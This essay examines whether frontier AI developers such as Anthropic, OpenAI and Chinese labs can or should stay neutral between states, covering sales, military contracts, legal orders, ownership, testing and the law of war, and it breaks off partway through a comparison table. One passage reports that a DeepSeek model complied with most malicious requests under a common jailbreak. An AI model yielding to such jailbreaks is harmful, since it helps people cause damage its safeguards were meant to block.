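# Can frontier AI developers stay geopolitically neutral, and should they?

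## What neutrality would mean for an AI developer

A frontier developer trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. It is geopolitically neutral if it treats states alike in selling its models, letting outsiders test them and working for armed forces, and if it takes no side in states' rivalries. The opposite is national alignment, in which a company deliberately serves one state or bloc, by choice or on a government's orders. Only a few companies build the most capable models, customers in most of the world use them, and each company is subject to the laws of a particular state.

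For years the leading laboratories treated neutrality as unproblematic, and OpenAI and Anthropic described their work as serving humanity at large. In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu sees this neutrality as partly "a political positioning" that reassured the public that AI would stay under civilian control. Neutrality became hard to claim in 2026. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried points to events including Anthropic's two disputes with the US government, one over military terms and one over foreign access.

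### Who the developers are and where they sit

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, also build their own models. The American leaders mostly don't release their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. Customers instead send requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut them off.

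Chinese companies more often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. There are also many more Chinese developers. Gul lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, among others. Their origins vary. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. That matters because the US restricts the sale of advanced chips through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before goods, technology or, since 2026, access to certain models may go to foreigners.

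How far behind the Chinese companies are depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public releases using an index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index, estimates that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Raschka's figures probably understate the lag a little, since laboratories may reach a score privately well before they release a model.

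Few frontier developers are based outside the US and China. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that independent tests ranked Large 4, from the French company Mistral, as the best model made outside the two countries, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code together, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents it as an example of openness. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The companies whose neutrality would matter most are therefore based in the US and China, whose rivalry makes neutrality hard.

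### Treatment, not answers and not effects

Much of the writing on "neutral AI" is about whether a chatbot is even-handed on political questions, which is separate from whether its developer is neutral between states. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a way to measure it: survey people on each side of an issue, ask whether an answer represents their view fairly, and prefer the answer whose lowest approval rate from any side is highest. A model could pass that test on Taiwan even if its developer worked for only one of the navies in the Taiwan Strait, and a developer that treated all governments alike could still release a model whose answers strongly favour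 some political viewpoints.

One finding from that literature does apply here. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, but that neutrality comes in degrees and a developer can sensibly aim for more of it. They also repeat an old objection from political theory, that staying out of a conflict tends to help the stronger party.

The objection has some force for AI. A developer that publishes its weights gives every government the same model, but a government with more computing power can do more with it. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. Neutrality as defined here is about how a company treats states, and equal treatment can have very unequal effects. Someone who cares mainly about effects may not value neutrality much.

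### Five questions to put to a company

"Treating states alike" is too loose to check, so it helps to split it up.

A developer's neutrality depends partly on who may use its models. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories*, which lists where the company sells access to developers, omits China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) goes further by barring any company more than half owned by firms headquartered in an excluded region, wherever it operates. One reason Anthropic gave was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that publishes its model's weights largely gives up control over who uses the model, so access is close to neutral in practice, whether or not the company intended that. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 even US start-ups and Fortune 500 companies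 were quietly using Chinese models.

In its military and intelligence work, a developer can treat armed forces alike by serving none of them or by serving all of them on the same terms. When Anthropic put its Claude model on classified US networks in 2025, its terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Such terms restrict what a military may do with the model, but they do not make the supplier neutral if only one side's military can buy it.

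A developer's neutrality depends partly on which governments have legal power over its model weights, data and service, which may be in different countries. A government might order a company to hand over stored data, keep the weights in the country or stop serving certain customers. Anthropic justified its ownership rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what the people in them want. American companies are also subject to orders from their own government. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The two legal systems differ a great deal, and Fried warns against overstating their similarity, but in neither country can a company's neutrality policy override a binding order.

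A developer's ownership and financing undermine its neutrality if any state can use its stake to steer the company, through votes, a board seat or the threat to withhold the next round of funding. A spread of foreign shareholders is weak evidence that no state can. Money for frontier AI comes from many states at once. In June 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Fortune (2026) counted Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its backers, along with the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Singapore's fund had just co-led a financing round, by its own account (GIC, 2026). Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which all have the same home state.

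Neutrality would affect who may test a developer's models and who sees the results. Tests for dangerous capabilities reveal what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. A government that sees the results weeks before others do learns something about its own defences and possibly about other people's weaknesses. The US lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models, reportedly after the company agreed, among other things, to let the government examine future frontier models before release. A neutral developer would give comparable testers in every state the same access at the same time, or give none of them access.

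### One company, five answers

Larkfield is an invented developer with its headquarters and most of its staff in Seattle.

| Question | What Larkfield does | How neutral is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model? | Sells wherever US law allows, at one price and on one set of terms | Neutral by policy, though US law keeps some buyers out |
| What military and intelligence work does it do? | Runs a special version for US intelligence analysts; turned down the same request from two foreign defence ministries | Partisan |
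| Whose legal orders can reach it? | Keeps its weights in Oregon, with a copy in Frankfurt | US orders reach the whole company; German orders reach mainly the copy |
| Who owns and finances it? | Three foreign state funds hold 9 per cent between them; no government has a board seat | Close to neutral |
| Who tests the models? | Gives US government testers each model three weeks before release; British, Japanese and Chinese institutes get it on release day | Partisan, by three weeks |

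Larkfield is neutral on two counts out of five, but that tally is a poor measure of its overall neutrality because the counts affect one another and differ in importance. Its open sales policy lasts only until the US government orders it to stop serving a customer, so its legal exposure can quickly end its neutrality on access. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on Larkfield would also reasonably give more weight to the intelligence contract than to who its shareholders are.

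But one answer can also change without the others. Larkfield could give all four sets of testers the model on the same day and still keep its intelligence contract. It would give up little by doing so unless the US government objected, and one part of its conduct would become neutral while the rest stayed the same.

### Four stances

A company is fully neutral if it gives neutral answers to all five questions. Full neutrality is the ideal behind Microsoft's 2017 proposal that technology companies act as a "digital Switzerland". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is fully neutral, if only because both withhold their services from China.

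A more modest stance is to be neutral in only some functions. A developer might share its safety research, or warnings about a dangerous flaw, with every government on equal terms, but still choose its customers and military work by nationality. Larkfield would be an example if it changed its testing dates.

A developer can also align with a state but set limits on its support, as Anthropic most clearly has. In 2025 it wrote that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests" and called for strong export controls. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude for any lawful military purpose. The dispute was over how far Anthropic would support a side it had already chosen, though people sometimes take the refusal as a step towards neutrality.

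Under alignment without limits, the company does whatever its home government lawfully asks, though it may not have chosen this arrangement. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command of the relationship between the Chinese state and its technology firms, although he notes that the interests of the state and the firms do not always overlap.

*Digital corporate autonomy* (Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025) sorts companies in a similar way, using three strategies from earlier work by Choer Moraes and Wigell. Under "business as usual" a company pushes back against state interference in trade. Under "one company, two systems" it splits its operations so that it can do business on both sides of a divide. Under "patriotic capitalism" it openly sides with its government or lobbies for measures that keep its country ahead. This last category is too broad for AI because it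 groups a company that would accept any lawful order with one that has set out what it will refuse. The Pentagon dispute was about that difference. The paper also studies the war in Ukraine, where technology companies seemed to choose sides on their own account, whether or not their home governments had asked them to. A company's alignment with its government is therefore not always a sign of pressure.

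### Why a neutral company is not a small Switzerland

The word "neutrality" comes from the law of war, where it means the status of a state that takes no part in an armed conflict between other states (Tang, 2026, *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*). The law of neutrality applies only during a war, and the rivalry between the US and China is not one. Under this law, a state is either a belligerent or a neutral, according to *“Strict” versus “Qualified” Neutrality*, a post on West Point's Articles of War blog. Lawyers disagree about whether a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression. Tang holds that states may not act on their own judgement of who deserves help, unless duties under the UN Charter take precedence or some other recognised ground excuses them.

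A neutral state gets protection in return for staying out of a war. Under the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), its territory is inviolable, and defending its neutrality by force is not a hostile act. A company has no territory of its own, so its offices and servers are all on some state's soil, and it cannot lawfully use force against that state. The Convention bases the neutrality of private persons on nationality, so nationals of a state outside the war count as neutrals. If that holds for companies, a US developer could not make itself neutral in a war that the US was fighting, whatever its terms of service.

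The Convention's closest parallel to AI sold over the internet is the telegraph cable. A neutral state need not stop private companies from exporting arms to a belligerent or carrying its messages. If it does restrict such traffic, it must restrict both belligerents equally and ensure that private cable owners also treat them equally. This is an old precedent for requiring impartial access to privately owned networks, though the neutral state is responsible for enforcing it, and only in wartime. How far the law governs private actors today is unsettled, but Tang thinks it can cover some sharing of cyber-defence intelligence by companies.

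### "Can" and "should"

Whether a developer *can* be neutral is a factual question that depends on whether the company could resist an order from its home state, find chips and capital without a government patron, and keep customers on both sides of a rivalry. Davutoğlu makes a factual claim of this kind: neutrality depends on insulation from "security logic", and that insulation is eroding.

Whether a developer *should* be neutral depends on what the states in question would do with the model, and on how much one trusts any of them. Anthropic's case for excluding Chinese-controlled companies rests on its expectation that hostile militaries and intelligence services would otherwise end up using its models, not on neutrality being impossible.

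Whether a developer can stay neutral and whether it should are separate questions. A company that cannot escape its government's orders can still decide whether to bid for military contracts and whom to invite to test its models, so proof that full neutrality is impossible would leave most of its choices open. A company that can stay neutral may still be wrong to do so if one of the rivals plans to use its model for an attack. People also disagree about who should make the choice. Fried interprets the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic as less about particular limits than about whether a private company may veto what a state does. A company that declared itself neutral would be claiming a larger veto than Anthropic did.

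## The case for staying neutral

The best-known case for neutrality predates the current AI industry and concerns computer security. On 14 February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a security conference in San Francisco that technology companies should become a "neutral Digital Switzerland" because governments had begun hacking civilian targets in peacetime. One example he gave was North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony in retaliation for a film.

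In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), which accompanied the speech, Smith promised on the industry's behalf to protect customers everywhere and never help anyone attack them, a policy he called "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". Companies would send security patches to all users, whoever was attacking them, and would refuse to assist any government's offensive operations. He proposed that governments sign a treaty not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. An independent body would publish evidence of which state was behind an attack.

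Smith argued for neutrality because he thought every government, whatever its politics, needed technology it could trust. Private companies own and run most of what states attack in cyberspace, from undersea cables to laptops. He gave no figures for lost sales, but a ministry that suspects its software supplier of helping a foreign intelligence service has a good reason to buy from someone else.

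The pledge also covered only cybersecurity, so a company could sell word processors to any defence ministry without breaking the pledge, provided it did not help the ministry hack.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, assessed the speech in 2017. It praised Smith for naming states as dangerous attackers without exempting his own, and for seeming to want his company to be loyal to its customers rather than to a nation. But the group thought his treaty was unrealistic, because the great powers carry out most of the attacks and nobody could enforce the treaty against them. Smith also hadn't explained how a company would resist pressure from its own country's police, intelligence agencies and armed forces, so a sceptic had little reason to believe that customers would come first. The Internet Governance Project (2025) took the same side when it criticised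 OpenAI for asking to be a national champion, a company that the state promotes and protects. It also warned that treating every digital dealing with China as a security threat would lead to restrictions on almost all technology.

*Digital Switzerlands*, a law review article by Kristen Eichensehr (2019), finds two separate ideas in the Swiss comparison, that companies are on a par with the states that try to regulate them and that they are in some sense neutral. A company could commit to neutrality without claiming to be on a par with states. Eichensehr also asked how anyone could stop companies from backsliding. By May 2026, Microsoft was among several companies that had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on terms similar to Google's, which allow "any lawful purpose" on classified networks, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI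 contracts*. Such an agreement may not break the letter of a pledge about hacking, but it is far from Swiss-style neutrality.

### Customers who fear being cut off

Smith's point about trust applies fairly directly to AI. A customer that builds its business or public services on a model needs the developer to keep serving it. A developer bound to one state may stop serving the customer, or work against it, if that state and the customer fall out. Customers who notice this risk will go elsewhere when they can, so a developer that wants the whole world's business should not bind itself to one state.

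The best evidence for the second premise is the US order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Formally it barred only foreign nationals, but DW, the German broadcaster, reported that these included some of Anthropic's own staff. European politicians had worried for some time about an American "kill switch", and *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described alarm well beyond Europe. Kerry (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the order conflicted with the administration's own campaign to export American AI. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) argued that buyers might now have to ask which model "can be accessed at all" before asking which was best.

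Some people see neutrality as a business opportunity. *Who will win the AI race?*, an article on a consultancy news site, recommends a "Switzerland strategy", arguing that a supplier that regulators accept in the American, Chinese and European blocs could do better than one that dominates a single bloc. The article has no example of such a company. Smaller firms are trying something like it. Plaud, a San Francisco company that makes an AI notetaker, told Fortune (2026) that positioning itself in Singapore would help it stand out to users around the world.

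Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks Europeans misread the June order. Washington cited a security problem, and Christakis argues that nobody should see the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right about the motive, but a customer in Lyon still lost access to the models, and it learned as much about its dependence as it would have if the harm had been intended.

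The more serious problem is that even a perfectly neutral American company would have had to obey the same order. Customers want a supplier that no government can shut off. Whether a government can do that depends on where the company is based and who holds the model weights. Publishing the weights would help customers more than declaring neutrality, because they could then run their own copies.

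Most customers also don't need a developer to treat everyone equally. A Spanish bank, for example, wants reliable service for itself and has no obvious stake in whether the developer sells to Russia on the same terms. The argument therefore supports firm promises to existing customers, but it supports full neutrality only for a company that wants customers on both sides of a rivalry.

### Safety warnings that rivals discount

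Suppose a developer warns that the next generation of models could help attackers bring down power grids, and asks every country to slow down. The warning is useful abroad only if foreign governments believe it. If the developer also works for one country's armed forces, a rival government can't easily tell whether the danger is real or the company wants the rival to fall behind, so it will discount the warning. A developer that wants rivals to listen should stay out of any one country's military effort.

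*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, applies much of this reasoning to Anthropic. The company argues that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and also that the US should keep a decisive lead over China, as it did again in *2028* (2026). The essay argues that the stronger the case for safety rules, the more reason Beijing has to see American labs as part of a national security project and their safety standards as a way to keep China out. Beijing also had more concrete grounds for suspicion. Reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and according to the essay, Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

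The same essay contains the best evidence against expecting much from neutrality. Anthropic refused the US military's terms in early 2026 and suffered considerably for it. Chinese analysts, as the essay describes them, took the clash as proof that the US government will not let a company's values or safety commitments interfere with national security. If the Chinese government already assumes that American developers are closely tied to the American state, a developer's declaration of neutrality is unlikely to change its mind. Neutrality would have to be visible to outsiders and hold up even when a government objected to it.

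The argument supports a narrower conclusion. A developer could keep its safety research separate from its lobbying for one country's lead in AI, and it could stay out of offensive operations against the countries it hopes to persuade. It could do both while still helping the Pentagon with administrative work such as payroll.

### Too much power for any one state

Many people who oppose aligning with a government worry less about sales or credibility than about what a government might do with the technology. They argue that very capable AI could let whoever controls it watch, outfight or outproduce everyone else. In their view, no government can be trusted with that much power, and a decent government can be followed by a worse one. A developer that puts its best models at one state's disposal helps create this danger, they argue, so it should refuse any state that asks.

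Employees have made versions of this argument. In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified work for the US military, arguing that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the deal anyway. A worker at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, told the Guardian that they joined a union because of AI's potential to empower authoritarianism "both foreign and domestic" (quoted in Carroll, 2026, *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*). That concern covers the worker's own side as well as rival states.

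The DeepMind staff seeking a union went further than the letter. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its dropped promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds. According to Nolan's report, 98 per cent of those voting backed the union bid, but only members of one union voted, and a union would represent about 1,000 people. Google DeepMind replied that it valued dialogue with employees and that no vote to unionise had taken place.

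Few of these demands would make a company neutral. A ban on unlawful weapons applies to every buyer, but the company could still sell to one side only. Ending contracts with two named militaries would still allow contracts with a third. The letter to Google contained one argument for going beyond limits. A supplier can't see what its customer does on a classified network, so harmful uses could occur without the staff's knowledge. Quartz (2026) quoted the letter's conclusion that rejecting all such work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google avoided those uses. If that is right, a developer with sincere limits should turn down classified work from every state. It would then be neutral in one important area, though it could still choose its civilian customers by nationality.

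It is less clear whether staff could force a company to be neutral. Staff protests pushed Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, in 2018. Citing such cases, Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI researchers and engineers are themselves geopolitical actors and should ask which states' interests their employer serves. But Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that their leverage now looked limited, and the signing of the 2026 deal supports that judgment.

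Outside the companies, people who share this worry often call for cooperation. Speaking in Shanghai, Lessig (2026) urged governments to work together so that AI serves everyone and "not just the powerful". Babic and Wong (2026) wrote that the US and China should look for common ground with friends and rivals instead of trying to win whatever the consequences. CoinGeek reported that Chinese groups calling for neutral global governance have said no nation should dominate AI or restrict others' access to it. This principle serves China's interests because China faces export controls, but that doesn't make the principle wrong.

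Middle powers have their own reasons to want AI developers to stay neutral. *AI Sovereignty*, from the Center for Digital Trust at a Swiss university, describes them as increasingly dependent on models and decisions they do not control.

Yet a neutral company does little to spread power. If it keeps its weights private and serves all states on equal terms, it remains a very powerful, unelected organisation. Eichensehr asked in 2019 whether companies without democratic attributes are legitimate powers at all. Shared control fits the premises better. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of middle powers build frontier models together, and a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical joint American and Chinese laboratory called OpenSeek.

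Even some supporters of dispersed power take a geopolitical side. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes giving access to the most dangerous capabilities to people who prove their identity and location, without testing their allegiance. But it recommends this partly to help democracies compete, arguing that China could not copy a plural system without losing control.

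### When a data centre becomes a target

The last argument is that military work can expose a developer's staff and servers to attack. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, protects civilians and civilian property, but work for an army can remove that protection. A developer that cares about its staff, and about the hospitals and banks that use its servers, should therefore not work for armies.

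How much this proves depends on how a company loses protection from attack. The law treats every object as either a civilian object or a military objective. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Horowitz (2024) explains in *The Business of Battle* that routers and cables can qualify when an army uses them, but that the property of a company supporting an army's medical services would stay protected.

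People lose their protection when they take a direct part in hostilities. Horowitz, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out its test, which has three conditions:

- The act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
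- The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

Civilians lose protection only if all three criteria are met, and only while they are taking part. If in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a protected civilian. According to a Geneva Academy report with the ICRC (2025), making and selling cyber tools does not count as taking part, just as working in a munitions factory does not. Supplying exact target coordinates for a particular strike can count. Sharing intelligence about cyber threats doesn't count if the aim is to defend civilian objects, but it might if the aim is to defend a military one.

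The law of war can treat parts of the same company differently. Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer, has a special version of its model for US intelligence analysts. If the US went to war, the sales staff who had sold that version would still be protected from attack. An engineer who spent a night adjusting it to produce coordinates for a specific strike might lose that protection, at least for that night. The servers in Oregon could become a military objective if the analysts relied on them, while the copy in Frankfurt would remain civilian if it served only German businesses.

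Commercial data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike soon afterwards damaged a third in Bahrain, though the drone may have landed nearby rather than hitting it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls these attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Kahn (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted banking and payments.

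Nobody has shown publicly that any army was using the Amazon data centres Iran attacked. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon would not have made them lawful targets, because a building can be one only if the military is using it or is about to. Iranian state television said the purpose of the strike was to find out what role the centres played in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that beforehand. One expert, Boulanin, told Euronews (2026) that the centres were very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful.

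Civilian customers face a risk when they share a data centre with an army, because the army's use can make the whole building a military objective. Just Security reports that the US and Israel would not count the civilian servers inside separately when judging whether an attack was excessive, whereas the ICRC would. Lawyers also disagree about backups. The Geneva Academy thinks destroying one site may bring no definite military advantage if the data can be rerouted at once, but UNIDIR holds that such backups must be disregarded when assessing that advantage.

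None of this is a reason for neutrality itself. A company that served every army on equal terms would be neutral, but it would have more buildings at risk than a company that served only one. Serving no army would be safer, and so would keeping military work on separate servers in separate places. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) recommends this separation wherever feasible, though the Geneva Academy admits that it can be expensive and sometimes technically impossible.

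Legal protection also helps only if the attacker respects it. On 31 March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. A US company might well have been named even if it had never worked for an army.

### Does neutrality favour the strong?

Critics of neutrality usually object that its effects are unequal, since a model sold to both sides of a war does more for the side with more computing power. Withdrawing from both sides doesn't solve this, because a large country may be able to build a substitute and a small one probably can't. Equal treatment also means treating an aggressor the same as its victim. *Digital Switzerlands* makes a related criticism, that companies anxious to look neutral may become passive and let governments' attacks on users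 go unchallenged.

The charge of passivity is weak against Smith's version of neutrality. He compared technology companies to the Red Cross, which takes no side but helps people who are hurt. Neutrality of this kind is a duty to defend, and it tends to favour victims because a security patch sent to everyone is most useful to whoever is under attack.

But the answer works less well for AI than it did for software updates. A patch fixes a vulnerability, whereas a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can help its user fix or exploit them. The NSA, which has reportedly been using Mythos, has both defensive and offensive missions. A developer therefore can't promise "zero percent offense" for a general-purpose model once a government has it. The developer can still share warnings and fixes with everyone, and give defenders early access to check their own systems.

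A rule can also be impartial and still hinder aggressors. A developer that refuses to help any government attack civilians treats all governments alike, but the refusal most affects those that want to attack civilians. A company could adopt this limit on conduct without selling to everyone.

The strongest reply is that a company that gives up neutrality will usually have to side with its home state, whose laws bind it and whose contracts it wants, rather than with whoever is weak or wronged. The home states that matter most here are the US and China, and each is the stronger party in most of its quarrels. When the home state is in the wrong, siding with it does more harm than staying neutral. But when the home state is helping a victim, as the US did in arming Ukraine, a neutral company withholds help it ought to give. How much this counts against neutrality depends mostly on how often one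 expects the home state to be in the right.

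## The case for taking a side

Two arguments support taking a side between states. The democratic argument is that very capable AI could determine which states dominate the rest, so developers should help democracies get it first. The duty argument is that a company owes support to its own state, whose government decides how to defend the country. For an American company, both usually lead to the same customer, the US government, and people often treat them as one argument. But they lead to different conclusions when Washington helps an autocracy or mistreats its own citizens, and they support opposite choices for a developer in Beijing.

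### Helping democracies to lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the democratic argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the US programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the plan at length and argues against it.

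The plan makes sense only if AI brings a great deal of military power. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million geniuses running in a data centre, with 10 million working on weapons research, 10 million on intelligence and so on. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This is an analogy rather than a calculation, but even a much smaller advantage would matter to a defence ministry.

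The argument also depends on some states being likely to abuse this power. Autocracies today rely on people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. His main concerns are autonomous drone armies, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice that would make all of these more effective. Among those who might use these tools, he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

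Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with better AI. AI might locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and if the rival took over through surveillance and propaganda, the country might never have a clear moment to retaliate. He also doubts that a country could defend itself if its AI were much weaker than its attacker's. Since each generation of models helps to build the next, whoever leads may be able to pull further ahead.

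A democratic lead would do less for people who already live under an autocracy. Richard D North (2025), commenting on the 2024 essay, argued that bad actors can do great harm with primitive AI, and he saw no obvious way for the West's AI to undermine governments that control what their citizens can find out. One of Anthropic's own examples supports him. Anthropic says Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance, none of which needed a frontier model. Amodei accepts that rival powers could each go on repressing their own people even if none could conquer the others. His proposal therefore addresses the danger of conquest better than the danger of repression inside China.

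Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* turns the argument into a policy programme and describes two possible futures for that year. In the better one, the US has closed the loopholes in its export controls, curbed the distillation of American models and promoted American AI abroad, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese economy and armed forces adopt them faster, and Chinese companies sell cheap systems to much of the developing world.

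Anthropic thinks a large US lead would also help safety. When companies are closely matched, it argues, they feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the US is well ahead.

The paper also presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models. The figures suggest that Chinese safeguards were weaker at the time, but autocracy may not be the reason. A company that is behind and short of chips has a motive to spend less on safety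 under any government.

For a developer, the democratic argument leads to choosing customers by who controls them. Anthropic adopted an ownership rule for this purpose in September 2025. Until then, Chinese companies could get round its regional ban by setting up subsidiaries elsewhere. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as a first for a US AI company. Anthropic also supplies American and allied defence and intelligence agencies, and Amodei gives the defence of democracies as the reason.

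OpenAI has also spoken of spreading "democratic AI", and in a 2025 submission to the US government it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

In practice these companies do not divide the world strictly into democracies and autocracies. Anthropic's distinction is closer to one between America's adversaries and everyone else. Two of its state backers, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, are not democracies. Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres as a danger, because their governments could seize the machines, but he considers them a smaller danger than China.

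### Whose lead would it be?

In the better future Anthropic describes, every leading laboratory is in the United States. Whether that gives democracies in general a lead depends on how Washington treats the other democracies. At the start of July 2026, the European Union was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, which the company had been giving selected partners since April. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU was making do with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Government concerns had also forced OpenAI to stagger the release of another model in June.

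The US does lead a technology coalition, called Pax Silica, but it is not the one Amodei describes. According to CEPA's *Pax Silica*, the members include Singapore and Israel but not Canada or the EU itself. Washington also asked its partners to coordinate their export controls while it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. Pablo Chavez, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, says Washington expects discipline from the coalition but makes exceptions for itself.

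A more formal arrangement would give allies a share in the AI itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership in which the US, its allies and the leading companies would pool money and resources to train frontier models. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined at one of three levels depending on how much they paid. He admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield would exclude China because he thinks a joint project with it is neither feasible nor desirable, since the technology has too many military uses and the risk of espionage is too high.

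He ranks the partnership against private projects and a purely national one, with 1 as the best score.

| Criterion | What it requires | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the system until rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
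| Non-adversarial | There is no race that tempts developers to take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Other states are unlikely to respond with threats or force | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Whoever runs the system is unlikely to use it against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

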